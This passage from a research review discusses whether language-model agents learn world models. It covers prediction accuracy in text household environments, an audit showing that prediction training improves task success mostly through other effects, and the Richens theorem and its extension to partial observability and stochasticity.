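The training episodes came from GPT-4o, and predictions were less reliable for weaker agents, whose odd actions were rare in those episodes. Training a ScienceWorld model on episodes from four agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised the ratio for GPT-4o mini from 0.49 to 0.81. As in Manhattan and Othello, varied behaviour in the training data helped the model handle unusual situations.

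The fine-tuned models' success rates in the predicted world also stayed close to the real ones in ALFWorld layouts and kinds of room that weren't in their training data. The models can't have memorised rooms they never saw, so this is evidence that they learned general rules for what actions do. The team gave them a full description of the starting state, so they didn't have to guess what the new rooms contained.

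### The contents of a closed drawer

Without such a description, even a perfect model of an environment will often mispredict. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict ALFWorld's responses from what the agent had seen so far. The model exactly predicted 99.7% of the responses that followed from this information, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects.

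When an agent opens a drawer for the first time, the rules of the household determine that the drawer will be open, but not what is inside. Let h be everything the agent has seen, a its action and o a possible response. The best achievable rate of exact predictions is the average of

max_o P(o | h, a)

which is the probability of the likeliest response. Suppose a certain kind of cabinet contains just a mug 26% of the time, and any other contents are rarer. A perfect predictor would always say "a mug" and be exactly right 26% of the time.

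In Garg's terms, the ceiling for these responses is below 100%. The model may be close to that ceiling or well below it, and we can't tell which from the 26% alone. A fairer test would compare the probabilities the model assigns to different contents with how often those contents occur. The same problem affects WebShop, where a world model can't predict which products a search will return. When *From Word to World* supplied the real search results at the start, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

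Guesses about hidden objects can still be useful. Gao and colleagues had an agent propose four actions at each step. A critic, a network that estimates the chance of eventual success, then chose among the actions based on their predicted results. The agent completed 66.4% of tasks this way, compared with 56.9% when it took the most common of its four proposals and 70.4% when the critic saw the true results. When the researchers deleted newly revealed objects from the true results, success fell to 59.1%, lower than with the imperfect predictions. This suggests that the guesses contained useful information, although the deletions may also have misled the critic by making full cabinets look empty.

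### Does learning to predict help an agent act?

Several recent methods train an agent to predict what its actions will do, in the hope that it will act better. If the agent succeeds more often after this training, that doesn't prove that better predictions are the reason, because the training may change the agent in other ways. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, separated the effect of better predictions from the training's other effects by giving some agents false information.

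They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning. One copy earned rewards for predictions that resembled the true next observation, and another for predictions that resembled a real observation from an unrelated step. A third received rewards by coin flip, regardless of its predictions. The table shows the results in ALFWorld, where the agents could choose from a list of allowed actions.

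| Rewards in training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the predictions much worse, yet it produced 89% of the gain in single-attempt success that training on true observations did. Training on coin flips produced 73% of that gain. Without the list of allowed actions, the agent trained on true observations succeeded in 9.0% of single attempts, while the other two each succeeded in more than 14%.

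The agents' behaviour suggests that the gains came from fewer failed steps and less repetition, both of which an agent can achieve without learning how the household works. Before training, 63% of steps in the first setting failed to carry out any action, often because the command was malformed or impossible. After training, between 14% and 20% did. The agents also spent far less time repeating the same few steps.

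So a rise in task success after prediction training is weak evidence of a better world model. But the audit doesn't show that a good world model is useless for acting. Even the agent trained on true observations predicted only 57% of outcomes correctly in ALFWorld, so the experiment provides little evidence about how near-perfect predictions would affect task success. In ScienceWorld, the share of correct predictions nearly doubled to 72%, but single-attempt success stayed below 2% in every condition. Che and colleagues also cite a study of Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later training.

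Predictions may help more when they are used to choose actions. Gao and colleagues trained their agent to prefer the actions whose predicted results the critic rated highest, and its success rate rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. Training the agent on its own most common choices left the rate almost unchanged, at 56.9%. Their full method, which repeats this during reinforcement learning, reached 87.5% success in ALFWorld, compared with 63.5% for standard training with a similar amount of practice. They didn't include a world model trained on mismatched observations, which would be the most direct comparison with the audit.

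### A theorem about long goals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025, earlier titled *General agents need world models*), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that if an agent is good enough at achieving a wide range of goals that take many steps, anyone who can watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves.

Their goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "go to room 1, then move right and end up in room 2", or a choice between such sequences. Let n be the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. Let δ be the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so that it succeeds at every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, its choices yield an estimate P̂ with

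|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any n above 1. When P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for n = 101. For n = 2 the limit is 0.68, which rules out very little.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the floor in the ring of four rooms is slippery, so that moving right from room 1 leads to room 2 with an unknown probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in place. The agent will make this move 100 times, and its first action sets the bet. If it starts with "left", it wins when at most k of the 100 moves succeed, and if it starts with "right", it wins when more than k succeed. An agent that picks the likelier win will start with "right" when k is small and "left" when k is large. If it switches when k is around 70, then p must be about 0.7.

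An agent's choices on one-step goals show which action is better, but not how likely each action is to succeed. If an agent in room 1 wants to be in room 2 after its next move, it should go right whether that works 99% of the time or 1%, since moving left never leads there. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals puts no limits on the transition probabilities.

The theorem is about agents that choose actions to reach goals. The taxi models instead gave probabilities for the next token directly, so the theorem doesn't necessarily explain why they could predict legal turns but behaved inconsistently.

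### Does the theorem apply to language models?

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, with some tradeoffs. If the agent acts at random, its failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between two bets always wins at least half as often as the best possible agent. The bets can also be simpler, such as a choice between three successes in a row and five failures in a row.

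| Assumption | A language model in a text environment | Can the theorem do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the whole state | Closed drawers hide objects | Yes, if goals concern the true state |
| The agent never acts at random | Models usually sample their output | Yes, if the failure rate is below one half |
| Every state can be reached from every other | A purchase in WebShop ends the episode | Not in either proof |
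| The states are finite and the rules fixed | True of a simulated household, doubtful for open conversation | Not in either proof |
| The failure rate holds for every goal the proof uses | Models can fail some goals completely | Perhaps, judging by one small experiment |

The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds because, as Cifuentes points out, it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. There, the agent can win its bets by moving at random until it has made the required moves, and it only has to judge at the start which bet is better. This works because there is no time limit. Cifuentes warns that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. Gao and colleagues, however, stopped their agents after 40 actions. The extension also fails if goals concern only what the agent observes, because an agent can then succeed without knowing the underlying states.

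The requirement about failure rates is the hardest to meet. If an agent always fails at some of the goals in the proof, δ is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested this case with agents in a random world of 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with small errors as long as the agents did well on average. The errors shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This result may not hold for a language model in a much larger world.

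The theorem is also hard to apply to benchmark scores because ordinary tasks reveal less about what an agent knows than bets on how often a move will succeed. Such a bet is close to a direct question about the transition probability, so an agent that reliably wins these bets must have the answer in some form. But an agent that has to put a clean plate in a cabinet can succeed by using the same sink and cabinet every time, without knowing what any other action in the house would do. A high success rate on household tasks therefore doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, however many steps the tasks take.

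Even when the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show whether the agent uses a world model to plan. A lookup table that listed the right first action for every bet would satisfy the theorem too.

The proof provides a test that needs no access to a model's activations, so outsiders could try it on commercial models. They could offer a language model bets about a simulated household whose rules they know, estimate the transition probabilities implied by its choices, and compare them with the true ones. They could also prompt the model for the same probabilities directly and check whether the probabilities it outputs match those implied by its choices.
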